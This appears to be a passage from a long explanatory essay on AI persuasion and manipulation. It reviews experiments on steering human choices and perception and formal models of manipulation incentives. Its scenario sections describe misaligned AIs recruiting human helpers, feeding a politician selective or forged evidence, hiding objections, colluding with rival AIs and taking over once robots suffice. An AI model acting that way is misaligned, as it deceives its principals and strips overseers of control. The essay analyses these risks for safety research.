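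A gatekeeper could guarantee a win by having a script type the phrase before they read anything. Real overseers can't do this, because there is no reason to build an AI if you will never read its output. The thread asked readers to suggest sentences for the AI, and they suggested many. These suggestions are weaker evidence than even the informal AI-box games, because no gatekeeper had to respond to them under the rules.

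### Steering choices without argument

Dezfouli and colleagues tested whether a program could find weaknesses in human decision-making by itself. Training such a program directly on people would have been far too slow, so they first trained a small neural network to imitate people who had done a simple task under normal conditions. They then trained the program, called the adversary, against this imitation, rewarding it whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

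In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face told them when they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it tried to make people prefer one of them. The imitation was built from the data of 484 people. When 157 new participants played, they chose the favoured square 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if equal rewards led to equal choices.

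The adversary usually began by rewarding the favoured square. It then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. If someone started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly increased the rewards for the favoured one. It never told the person anything false.

This worked only because the adversary had a good model of its target. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained a version against a standard learning algorithm, it got that algorithm to choose the favoured option 73% of the time, but got the imitation of people to do so only 58% of the time. The version trained on human data got the algorithm to choose the favoured option about 55% of the time. This supports the argument from data, since the adversary's success depended mostly on knowing how its target learns. It also suggests that an AI would have little success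 with tricks that aren't tailored to its target.

The second task gave the adversary much less power. People saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common kind but hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could only change when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how each person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. That is about 23% more, but only about two extra errors per person in 350 trials.

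The third was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could hand some to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they handed over, and the partner decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings played the partner against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to equalize the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap in games with 155 people, so the same method can steer people towards a fair outcome.

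These results fall far short of the strong claim. The participants had no reason to care which square they chose, could earn only cents, and were not resisting anyone. The adversary also controlled the consequences of every choice, which is more power than conversation alone provides. That control makes the study more relevant to the middle claim, because an adviser that decides when an official hears about each policy's successes has similar control over the evidence, although the official can also ask someone else.

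People also differ in how easily they can be steered. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) analysed the same kind of adversary in the square-choosing and key-pressing tasks and classed 36% of people as resistant. A simple model of someone's earlier behaviour predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The resistant people were nearly indifferent between the options to begin with. An AI could use such a model to choose its targets, but defenders could also use it to warn people or detect steering. That 36% of people resisted in a game with trivial stakes is mild evidence against the strong claim, at least for this method.

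*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used moral dilemmas instead of squares. AI agents selected which dilemmas people saw, and the selection predictably made people's moral choices diverge. These choices are closer to the decisions that worry writers on AI risk. But the agents may only have found dilemmas on which people already disagreed, without changing anyone's mind.

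### Images that mislead people and drive neurons

Much of the support for comparing persuasion to hacking comes from a weakness in computer vision. Researchers can use a neural network to compute slight changes to a photograph of an elephant that make the network confidently label it a clock. People still see the elephant, with some noise on it. If people were also vulnerable to such patterns, that would be some evidence that human brains have exploitable weaknesses.

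Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether adversarial alterations to images also influence people. In their first experiment, 38 participants saw a picture very briefly and chose between its true category and the one that the alteration favoured. Their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with a control picture in which the same alteration was upside down.

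The next three experiments had nearly 400 participants each and no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and were asked, for example, which of two almost identical omelettes looked more like a cat. On average, they gave the answer that the neural networks predicted about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was detectable even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a 256-level brightness scale. With changes that small, people in one experiment gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a neural network that had not been used to create the alterations gave it 85.3% of the time. People made few mistakes when they had to name what a single altered picture showed.

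An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with neural networks on such images was weak and varied a lot, and fell to nearly chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. The two results can both be right, since 52% is close to chance but still a real bias. Veerabadran and colleagues suggested that a weak effect might matter if somebody applied it to a whole population, but a two-point bias in judging images would be almost useless for controlling one particular person.

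In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much larger effects with larger alterations and a better model. They used networks trained to withstand adversarial images, which makes the networks' errors more like human ones. They computed alterations that would fool those networks, then showed each altered picture for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose which of nine kinds of animal they saw. With the largest alterations in the range that most researchers assumed people would barely notice, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a specific animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

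This result is the best experimental support for the argument from imagination. Vision researchers had assumed that human perception was stable within this range, partly because nobody had found an image that disrupted it. Gaziv and colleagues then found many by using better models of human vision. They could not compute an attack on a human brain directly, as one can on a network, so they attacked a model and relied on the result carrying over to people. If language models become accurate enough models of human readers, a similar search might find messages that work on people.

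However, it is a large step from changing how people see pictures to changing what they believe. Someone who mistakes a dog for a cat after a fifth of a second usually has no stake in the answer. The effect persisted when Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, but people take much longer over important decisions. The altered pictures also contained visible features of the new animal, so in some cases the participants may have been describing the picture fairly accurately. A gatekeeper has memories, reasons and other people to consult, and the experiment did not test whether an optimized input could override those.

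Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) controlled brain cells more directly in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. They recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the brain's visual pathway, in monkeys. They used a neural network to predict how each recording site would respond to an image, then generated images to produce the response they wanted. Some images made individual sites fire faster than natural images did. Others aimed to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and gave the researchers more independent control over groups of sites than earlier methods had, though that control was imperfect.

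A later paper, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, appears to describe the same data. The recordings came from three macaques that saw 640 natural-looking images as well as the artificial ones. The experimenters showed each image 31 to 51 times and averaged the cells' responses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

The experiment shows that an optimized picture can put part of a brain into a state that ordinary scenes rarely, if ever, produce. But the researchers needed recordings from the animal's own brain to build the model, and a chatbot doesn't have such recordings. They also controlled, for only a fraction of a second, an area that processes shape and other visual features, and did not try to control what the monkeys did. Most beliefs and decisions depend on many parts of the brain, and on memories that one image can't rewrite.

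This research is moving towards emotion. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019), the researchers described plans to extend their model to the inferotemporal cortex, which feeds into the amygdala, a region involved in processing emotions. Bashivan hoped this might one day help treat mood disorders. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers have since generated images that should strongly activate the human amygdala, according to a model of it. Strong activation in the model doesn't show that the images would frighten or please anybody.

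Veerabadran and colleagues left open whether subtle alterations could make a politician look more trustworthy. Siemiątkowski and Sobieszek (2026) report a related result in *Neural Network Methods of Explaining and Manipulating Warmth and Competence Judgments*. In two studies with 2,159 participants, they used a neural network to change how warm or competent a face seems. Photographers already do this with lighting and make-up, and a voter who likes a politician's face can still look up the politician's record.

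## How could manipulation lead to catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of people's control over their future. Manipulation could cause this only if the people whose beliefs changed then did something irreversible or failed to stop it. Most of the scenarios require much less than mind hacking, and they differ mainly in who is manipulated. The targets might be the public, the people deciding what a helpful AI should aim for, a few recruits, or a leader with a trusted adviser.

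### A public that reasons worse

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, argued in 2020 that persuasion tools could be dangerous before any AI could take power for itself. He meant tools that people would use on one another, such as feeds that choose what each reader sees, chatbots, and coaching programs that follow a conversation and suggest what to say next. He expected the tools to improve gradually along with defences against them, leaving society reasoning only somewhat worse than before. But a society that is worse at noticing problems is also worse at noticing that an AI is unsafe. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, lists an extreme version, in which such tools damage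 collective reasoning so badly that humanity stumbles into some disaster.

Kokotajlo thought even a tool that made an ideology's messages spread 10% more readily would matter, because the advantage compounds. If two messages start with the same number of readers and one gains 10% on the other in each round of sharing, it will have about 11 times as many readers after 25 rounds (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). This assumes the rival never gets the same tool and neither message runs out of new readers, so the real advantage would be smaller.

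In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explained why the damage might last. Religions and political movements already compete for members, and the ones that push their members to convert others tend to grow. But children often soften or drop their parents' beliefs, and false ideas lose some followers when events contradict them. AI tutors and companions that repeated an ideology faithfully for years would weaken both checks. People would also have good reason to fear other groups' AIs, and might let their children hear only their own group's. In the extreme case, Barnes expected either isolated camps that can't cooperate or authoritarian governments that nobody can remove. Both would probably handle dangerous technology badly.

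Barnes sketched pessimistic, central and optimistic futures. In the pessimistic one, people trust their AI assistants more than their friends on technical questions, and companies fight regulation by having companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being shut down. In the central one, about 1% of people regularly talk to an AI that promotes a small cult, or have given money to one. Assistants in this future have learned to give users good arguments for what they already believe and poor ones for the other side, because users rate such answers highly. In the optimistic one, state propaganda is so clumsy that people laugh at it, and most people choose assistants that independent groups have certified as truthful.

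To test whether chatbots would object to regulation, a commenter asked GPT-3, an early language model, about an imaginary bill to restrict chatbots. In five trials it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once. The commenter suspected that chatbots would pick up pleas for their own welfare from public debate without any prompting from a company, and that training might then reward the most moving pleas. Five trials with mixed results are weak evidence that this would happen.

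This scenario doesn't require the strong claim, and it may not even require the weak claim that AI systems outdo the best human persuaders. Barnes suspected that friends and partners influence people's views far more than campaigns do. Campaigns can't spend as much time with every voter as a friend or partner does, but an AI of ordinary persuasive ability could. AI systems have in fact already beaten expert humans at persuasion in text conversations, a result that Clark (2026) called definitive in *Import AI 462*.

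Another commenter on the essay thought Barnes had focused too much on exotic possibilities, and described a more mundane scenario without AI companions or charismatic chatbots. In it, one censor with AI assistants does work that used to take hundreds or thousands of people, and AI makes propaganda twice as effective as it was in 2020. The commenter thought ideologies with these tools would take over populations from ideologies without them.

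The link between bad public reasoning and catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument. Rival groups may get similar tools and offset each other's influence, or the tools may help whoever has the better evidence. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that radio and printing became more truthful once more people had access to them. Kokotajlo replied that science and business seem to move towards the truth over time, but that religion and politics don't. Barnes noted that predictions of a decline in public reasoning have usually been wrong, and thought social media probably hadn't increased polarization.

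Society will also have little time to deteriorate if an AI that could take power by itself arrives soon after a persuasive one. Barnes gave what she called "very made-up" estimates of the chance that $100 million of dedicated effort could produce a dangerous persuader at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15% for an AI that about half of people would trust above all other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. She gave 30% for a companion with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% for an assistant that people trusted to filter their news. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations. She judged the threat, considered separately from alignment, to be about ten times smaller than that of the usual alignment failures, though she thought persuasion across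 society might play a significant part in a quarter of disasters from such failures.

### Values that go wrong without an enemy

An AI could also damage people's values while trying to help them. Dai described this possibility in two December 2018 posts listed on the forum page *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their moral instincts in a narrow range of situations, and a powerful AI could quickly put them in situations far outside that range.

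He gave the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. The player wants to know whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first makes a difference, and whether that still helps if nobody will ever load the saved copy. Identical creatures may also be alive in other copies of the game. Most people have no instinct they would trust about these questions. Always leaving the game running isn't safe either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

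A person might find an AI adviser's arguments overwhelming. Suppose people ask the AI to find out what they would most want the future to be like. It considers a vast number of possibilities and keeps those that people respond to most strongly. People will respond to some of these for bad reasons, much as a search over slightly altered photographs turns up some that people see as the wrong animal. Dai thought that an AI could in effect be looking for inputs that break people's values, even if neither it nor its developers intended harm.

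Training could make this worse. A developer who wants an AI to be good at ethics might ask it for arguments and have philosophers grade them. The AI would then learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing. Moral philosophy has no equivalent of the checkers that can catch a convincing but invalid proof in mathematics. A commenter on Barnes's essay thought that the gap between persuading people and being right was wider in philosophy than anywhere else. This would lead to catastrophe if people became convinced of a mistaken ethical theory and used powerful AI to impose it permanently, thinking that things were going well.

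Dai also worried about people who deliberately try to change others' values, and thought that attackers would have an advantage. An attacker can tell whether an attempt worked by checking whether the target now says or does what the attacker wanted, so an AI can easily learn from the results. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Someone who refused all outside contact would be safe from manipulation but would also lose the conversations that help people think better about morality. Dai expected those with simple, fixed aims to do better in such a contest than people who are unsure what is right.

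The accidental version needs something like the weak claim, but only for moral arguments. The AI has to be better at making moral arguments convincing than people are at spotting the errors in them. It doesn't need to overcome resistance, since people have asked for its guidance.

One critic objected that people can reason explicitly, notice that they are in unfamiliar territory and slow down. Dai answered that explicit reasoning is often wrong for a long time, and that cults and Nazism show people failing to protect themselves even from human persuaders. Another critic thought instinct was the better safeguard, because people might instinctively reject a grand theory that called for killing a whole class of people. Dai came to see instinct and explicit reasoning as checks on each other, though he noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. A third critic asked why an AI that shared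 people's values wouldn't also share their wish not to have those values corrupted. It would share that wish, but the hard part would be distinguishing corruption from learning.

The argument also assumes that people act on their new convictions before they have time to reconsider. If they postponed large, irreversible decisions, a mistaken ethical theory could do only limited damage. Experiments can test only part of this scenario, because they can measure how persuasive an AI is about ethics but not whether its conclusions are correct.

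### Human helpers

A misaligned AI might need people to do things for it, at least until it had robots that could replace them. In the essay that expects slightly superhuman persuasion to be enough, the AI finds several ambitious people and helps each of them gain influence. It gives more help to those who make progress and abandons the rest. Eventually one of them leads a government, which can build the infrastructure and weapons that the AI wants. Persuading a gatekeeper to let it out would be a smaller example of getting people to act for it.

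The argument relies heavily on history. Twentieth-century dictators gained enough power to order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin got a nuclear bomb. The inference is that if people could do this with ordinary human persuasion, an AI that was somewhat more persuasive could do it too. One objection is that dictators also need luck. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. But an AI could also wait for a crisis, and by backing many people at once it would depend less on any one person's luck.

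However, the essay doesn't address one problem with backing many people. Recruits who fail may later talk about what helped them, so backing more people also creates more potential witnesses. History also makes seizing a country look easier than it is, because the many people who tried and failed are mostly missing from the record.

A commenter on the essay imagined a less dramatic scenario, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable AI of no great intelligence. They might never have cooperated otherwise, but each trusts the AI, and it can put them in touch. The commenter thought that five slightly above-average people with different skills would be formidable if they trusted each other through the AI. They might get the AI access to a politician who avoids computers, or discredit someone who wanted to restrict it. But the commenter had also noticed that the people who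 fall in love with chatbots are mostly not the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful for this.

The essay describes the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like most people, are fond of what they have made. Companies and governments run code that these firms' models wrote, and a great many people talk to the models, so an AI that won over one such leader could spy on or influence people all over the world. This part of the scenario needs the least persuasion, because the leader would only have to believe that the company's own product was safe.

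Another commenter asked what an AI would do with a government if it still couldn't run a civilization without people. Someone replied that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, hurry the production of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. They also pointed out that, apart from the takeover, events would look much the same if researchers really had solved alignment, so the lie would be hard to spot. Persuasion alone wouldn't be enough in this scenario, because the AI would also have to design and control machines.

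Recruitment depends on the middle claim, though a weaker AI might manage with recruits who already wanted power and only needed help. An acquaintance of the author doubted that any of this would work, arguing that power is something like an efficient market, where other people have usually already spotted the easy opportunities. The acquaintance also argued that people notice when something strange is happening and push back, whereas a computer stays vulnerable to an attack until somebody fixes it. The author agreed that people resist, but answered that political geniuses have sometimes overcome this resistance in troubled times.

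### A small group in power

The AI in these plots could just as well be obeying a ruler or company that directs its persuasion. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and censors, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI reduced the number of censors from thousands to a few, a ruler would depend less on them, and AI persuasion could make the people still needed more loyal.

In Barnes's pessimistic future, an authoritarian state makes technology companies compete to build AI companions that promote the official ideology. Its schools use AI tutors, and researchers spend years finding out which methods of teaching the ideology work best. They judge this partly from pupils' conversations, which help predict who is likely to join a protest. In her central scenario, which is less overt, chatbots avoid controversial subjects, nudge people on minor ones, and filter out dissent so quickly that few people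 see it.

States were already doing some of this work by hand when Barnes wrote. She cited an estimate that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, roughly 0.5% of the total, to improve opinion of the Communist Party, and she thought a language model could easily do their job. But she also cited a study of 2016 data that found no sign that the Chinese state was automating its propaganda.

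Such rule could become permanent if society passes what Barnes called a probable "point of no return". Once persuasive systems are widespread, whoever controls them can take over any attempt to check which AIs are truthful by deciding which checkers people trust. If most people used honest assistants before then, the assistants could protect them. Which kind of system arrives first might therefore matter more than how persuasive either one is.

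The weak claim would be enough here, and a regime that controls the schools and the internet might not even need that. But this also limits how much AI adds. In Barnes's central scenario, AI tutors are only slightly better at indoctrination than the teachers they replace. Developers would find it hard to train an AI to change opinions over several years, because they would have to wait years to see what worked. And people under a dictatorship may repeat what it wants to hear without believing it, though the regime may be content with public obedience.

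The risk also depends on who has access to persuasive AI. A commenter on the essay about slightly superhuman persuasion hoped that AI would let many more people compete for influence and spread power more evenly. Another replied that the machines are extremely expensive, and that the few who own them could use them to keep everyone else out. The second outcome is more likely if only a few people continue to control the most persuasive systems.

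### The trusted adviser

The scenario with the politician and the longtime aide involves a single person, and the AI hardly has to argue. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people go wrong by imagining the AI as a salesman. A customer has reasons to distrust a salesman, whereas the politician has every reason to trust an adviser that is usually right. The post grew out of the AI 2027 tabletop exercises, which were designed to help people understand a world like the one in that forecast. At one stage, when AIs are better than people at every remote job and have made AI research 100 times as fast, players must decide how persuasive the AIs are. The post's author, who has run several of these exercises, believes that most players set the level too low.

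The post goes through the ordinary reasons people believe things, and most of them would lead the politician to believe the AI. The AI has been useful before. Colleagues consult it too, so they tend to agree with it, and it can present a request as something that will help the politician's constituents or chances of re-election. It also knows which kinds of evidence have convinced the politician in the past, and can leave out the rest without lying. The main obstacle is a habit of checking claims, which the author expects most officials to lack.

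The author rejects the objection that governments will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to matter, because they have already started. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon's network would carry xAI's Grok model alongside Google's AI, and that leading models would soon be on all the department's networks, including classified ones. A commenter added a British case, in which police justified a ban on Israeli football fans partly by citing an earlier visit to the UK that an AI had invented. That was an error, not a plot, but it shows officials acting on an AI's claim without checking it.

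Another objection is that the aide will protest and the truth will come out. The author replies that the AI may summarize the protest unfairly or never show it to the politician, and that even a face-to-face complaint would be one argument against many. The post's historical example is the tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. This is a poor comparison, because the executives had money at stake and may not have believed what they said, while the politician would gain nothing from losing a loyal aide.

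A rival AI might expose the lie, but only if it is in a position to see the lie and wants to report it, and the two AIs might collude instead. Even if they openly disagreed, the politician might decide that AIs sometimes do and carry on, or switch to trusting the rival. A politician who stopped trusting all AIs would be safer, but the author expects those who don't use AI to lose out to those who do.

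In the comments, a critic compared the AI to a human technical adviser. Such advisers often exaggerate the threats their own field studies, and some have political loyalties that affect their advice. Politicians trust them too much or too little, which causes real problems but hasn't destroyed democracies. The critic expected AI advisers to be much the same unless events became too complicated for leaders to follow even with help, and doing nothing became disastrous. The critic also thought developers would probably restrict what their systems say about the largest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned, and asked for an example of something catastrophic that an AI could convince people of and that human advisers wouldn't have brought about anyway.

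The author answered that biased human advisers have had trouble reaching many decision-makers at once, and that leaders have still mostly judged the advice for themselves. An AI would be more like an adviser and an executive assistant combined. It would summarize the documents and conversations a leader uses to judge its advice, and it could do the same for everyone else in the building. The author thought a catastrophe might come from many smaller decisions adding up, or from a few crucial ones, such as dismissing the one person who would have objected, rather than from a single lie.

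An AI that influences everyone at once can lead them all to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader follows the majority view of nine advisers, each of whom has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time. If all nine get their view from the same AI, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, even though each adviser is as reliable as before. The leader will also be overconfident because all nine agree. A misaligned AI could do more damage than this by answering most questions accurately and misleading the advisers only on those that matter to its goals.

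The critic turned out to have been thinking of somewhat weaker systems than the author, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about how capable the AI is. The critic's comparison is convincing for systems whose reasoning an official can follow and compare with other people's. It becomes less convincing as the systems get better, because officials will give up more by refusing to defer and will find the advice harder to check. The critic prefers to describe the problem as building strategy advisers that people can safely defer to, which also points to a different remedy. Training officials to resist clever rhetoric would do little about an adviser whose advice is nearly always good.

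The scenario relies on the middle claim, but it also requires an AI that has a goal its developers didn't intend and gives good advice for long enough to earn trust without revealing that goal. The author points out that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people must always be vigilant. Getting caught could set the AI back badly, though, if the politician kept the forged think-tank paper and someone traced it to the AI. The author fears that many politicians would dismiss even that as a mistake.

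## How is manipulation by AI defined formally?

An adviser who never lies can still influence a decision by choosing which facts to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how far this can go when the listener reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the adviser is doing. A politician with an AI adviser, by contrast, can't see how the AI picks what to show. The model is still a useful baseline, because any influence beyond its limits must come from some weakness in the listener or some mistake about the adviser.

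### Persuading a perfect reasoner

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows these choices.

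Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones.

Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. The result points to guilt for all 300 guilty defendants and 300 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees this result knows that the chance of guilt is 50% and convicts, because the model assumes that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge acquits the other 400, so the prosecutor wins 60% of cases, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

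No honest investigation can do better. After this one, the judge's belief in guilt is 50% in six cases out of ten and 0% in the other four, so it averages 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before. The average stays the same for every investigation, because a rational person who expected the evidence to raise their belief on average should have raised it already. Since the average has to stay at 30%, the belief can reach 50% in at most 30 / 50 = 60% of cases.

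The same division limits how often a gatekeeper can be persuaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gatekeeper thinks there is a 1% chance that a boxed AI is safe, and would release it only if that chance rose to 95%. Honest evidence could then persuade the gatekeeper at most 0.01 / 0.95, or about 1.05%, of the time. If the AI is unsafe, the limit falls to about 0.05%. These limits don't depend on the AI's intelligence. The strong claim therefore holds only if the listener reasons imperfectly or misjudges the speaker.

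Real people do both, and misjudging the speaker may be more dangerous. If the judge believes the prosecutor is reporting the result of a perfectly accurate test, but the prosecutor reports "guilty" whatever the test shows, the judge will convict every defendant without making a logical error. The politician who trusts a usually reliable AI adviser could go wrong in the same way.

The model also leaves out payments and threats, which Kamenica (2019) separates from persuasion, so a perfectly rational gatekeeper might still take a bribe. Another difficulty, raised in the discussion of an economist's forum post, *bayesian persuasion*, is that the model needs a list of all the possible states of the world, which is practically impossible to write down in most cases. Unlike in the judge's example, a clever speaker can exploit this by presenting an argument that the listener had never considered.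 People often meet such arguments, and the averaging rule gives little guidance on how far they should be moved by them.

### Four marks of manipulation

The prosecutor leaves the judge no better off, since the judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time with or without the investigation. Most people would still hesitate to call this manipulation, because the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor produced the evidence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reviews earlier definitions and finds that they depend on four features: the system's incentive to change the person, its intent to do so, how covert the influence is, and whether it harms the person. Definitions differ in which of these they require.

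For example, suppose a developer trains a language-learning app's chatbot by rewarding it whenever a subscriber renews. A user says they might cancel and join an evening class. The chatbot replies, truthfully, that many adults drop out of evening classes, but doesn't mention that many people give up on apps too. The user renews.

The chatbot had an incentive to manipulate, since replies that keep subscribers earn more reward. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because a system can fail to discover a tactic that would have earned more reward. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. The chatbot might have learned this line from sales talk in its training text, in which case it would have used the line whatever the developer rewarded.

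Intent is harder to establish. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines a system as intending a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One reply can't show this, because the chatbot might have produced it by chance. Researchers could change the set-up so that such remarks made users more likely to leave, retrain the chatbot, and see whether it found another way to keep them. If it did, that would be evidence that the original remark was meant to keep subscribers.

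The influence was partly covert. The user knew that a company runs the chatbot, but probably didn't know that training had favoured replies that keep people paying. Under the paper's definitions, the reply would be persuasion if the user had known this and accepted it, and coercion if they had known but not accepted it, though coercion seems a strong word for a remark about evening classes. Asking users whether they noticed being influenced isn't a reliable test of covertness, because the question itself may lead them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a reasonable stand-in for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For instance, a company could mention the chatbot's purpose in its terms of service without making the remark any less effective.

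Nobody can tell from the conversation whether the user was harmed. A common test is whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted, and this user might have loved the evening class or left after two weeks. Arguably, though, a one-sided answer harms people by interfering with their judgement, however things turn out.

Whether the chatbot manipulated the user depends on the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them, which fits the chatbot's reply quite well. Akbulut and colleagues require the system to get around the person's capacity to reason, and one true but selective fact is a borderline case. If the chatbot had openly said that it wanted to keep the subscription and then tried to make the user feel guilty, its reply might well count as manipulation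 under the second definition but not the first. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the meaning also varies between fields. In law, manipulation may mean inducing someone to take an action they didn't originally intend, which would cover both the chatbot and an honest salesman.

### How training can reward changing the user

Incentives are the easiest of the four to study formally, because they depend on how developers train a system. A system that predicts which news articles people will click can improve its score by making better predictions or by making people more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. Sometimes designers want this, as when a collision alarm makes drivers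 crash less often, but a news recommender isn't meant to change its readers.

One apparent solution is to reward the system only for its immediate results, so that it gains nothing by changing people now to earn more later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting raises the learner's score by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a whole point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary training produced learners that did.

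The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher over time, so the method copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. The reward for each round was the same as before, but the training now also selected learners by their results over several rounds.

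In a simulated news service, the same method made recommenders accurate sooner, but the simulated readers' interests also changed faster and further. These recommenders caused more change than ordinarily trained ones with the same accuracy only when their accuracy was above 60%, so only the stronger systems benefited from changing readers. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. The result shows that rewarding only immediate clicks may not be enough if a company then keeps whichever version did best over a month. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change readers.

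*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows that the choice of measure can change which recommender looks better. In one of its simulations, an ordinary recommender scored 7.49 when judged by users' preferences at the time, but −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences. A recommender penalized for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively.

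Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the model, an AI's actions can change a person's state of mind, and the person's evaluation of each action can depend on that state. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more at +100.

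Many systems that recommend content effectively maximize this sum:

total reward = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃) + …

Here a₁ is what the AI does on the first day, θ₁ is Bob's state of mind that day, and R is how he rates the action in that state of mind. The system adds up how much Bob likes each thing when he sees it. The sum doesn't distinguish between pleasing Bob and making him easier to please. The table shows what ten days of conspiracy theories would score, depending on whose opinion counts, if ten days of doing nothing score 0.

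| Whose opinion counts | Score for ten days of conspiracy theories | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Leaves him alone |

Using Bob's initial opinion gives the answer most people would want here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the AI keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

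Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. Converting Bob brings a benefit only from the third day, so an AI that looked two days ahead would have no reason to do it. But clickbait wins clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a short-sighted system uses it and a far-sighted one might not. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either led to unwanted influence in some cases or was so cautious that the AI could hardly do anything. The most cautious allows an action only if the person, in every state of mind they could be in, would prefer it to having no AI at all, so in Bob's case the AI must do nothing.

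*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove an AI system's incentive to control users' preferences without deciding which preferences are good. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For a news recommender rewarded for clicks, one arrow runs from the recommendation straight to the reader's clicks, since people click on things that already interest them. Another route runs from the recommendation to the reader's preferences and from there to later clicks. The system has an incentive to control the preferences only if such a route passes through them to the reward. The paper therefore proposes training the system as if the arrow from recommendations to preferences didn't exist.

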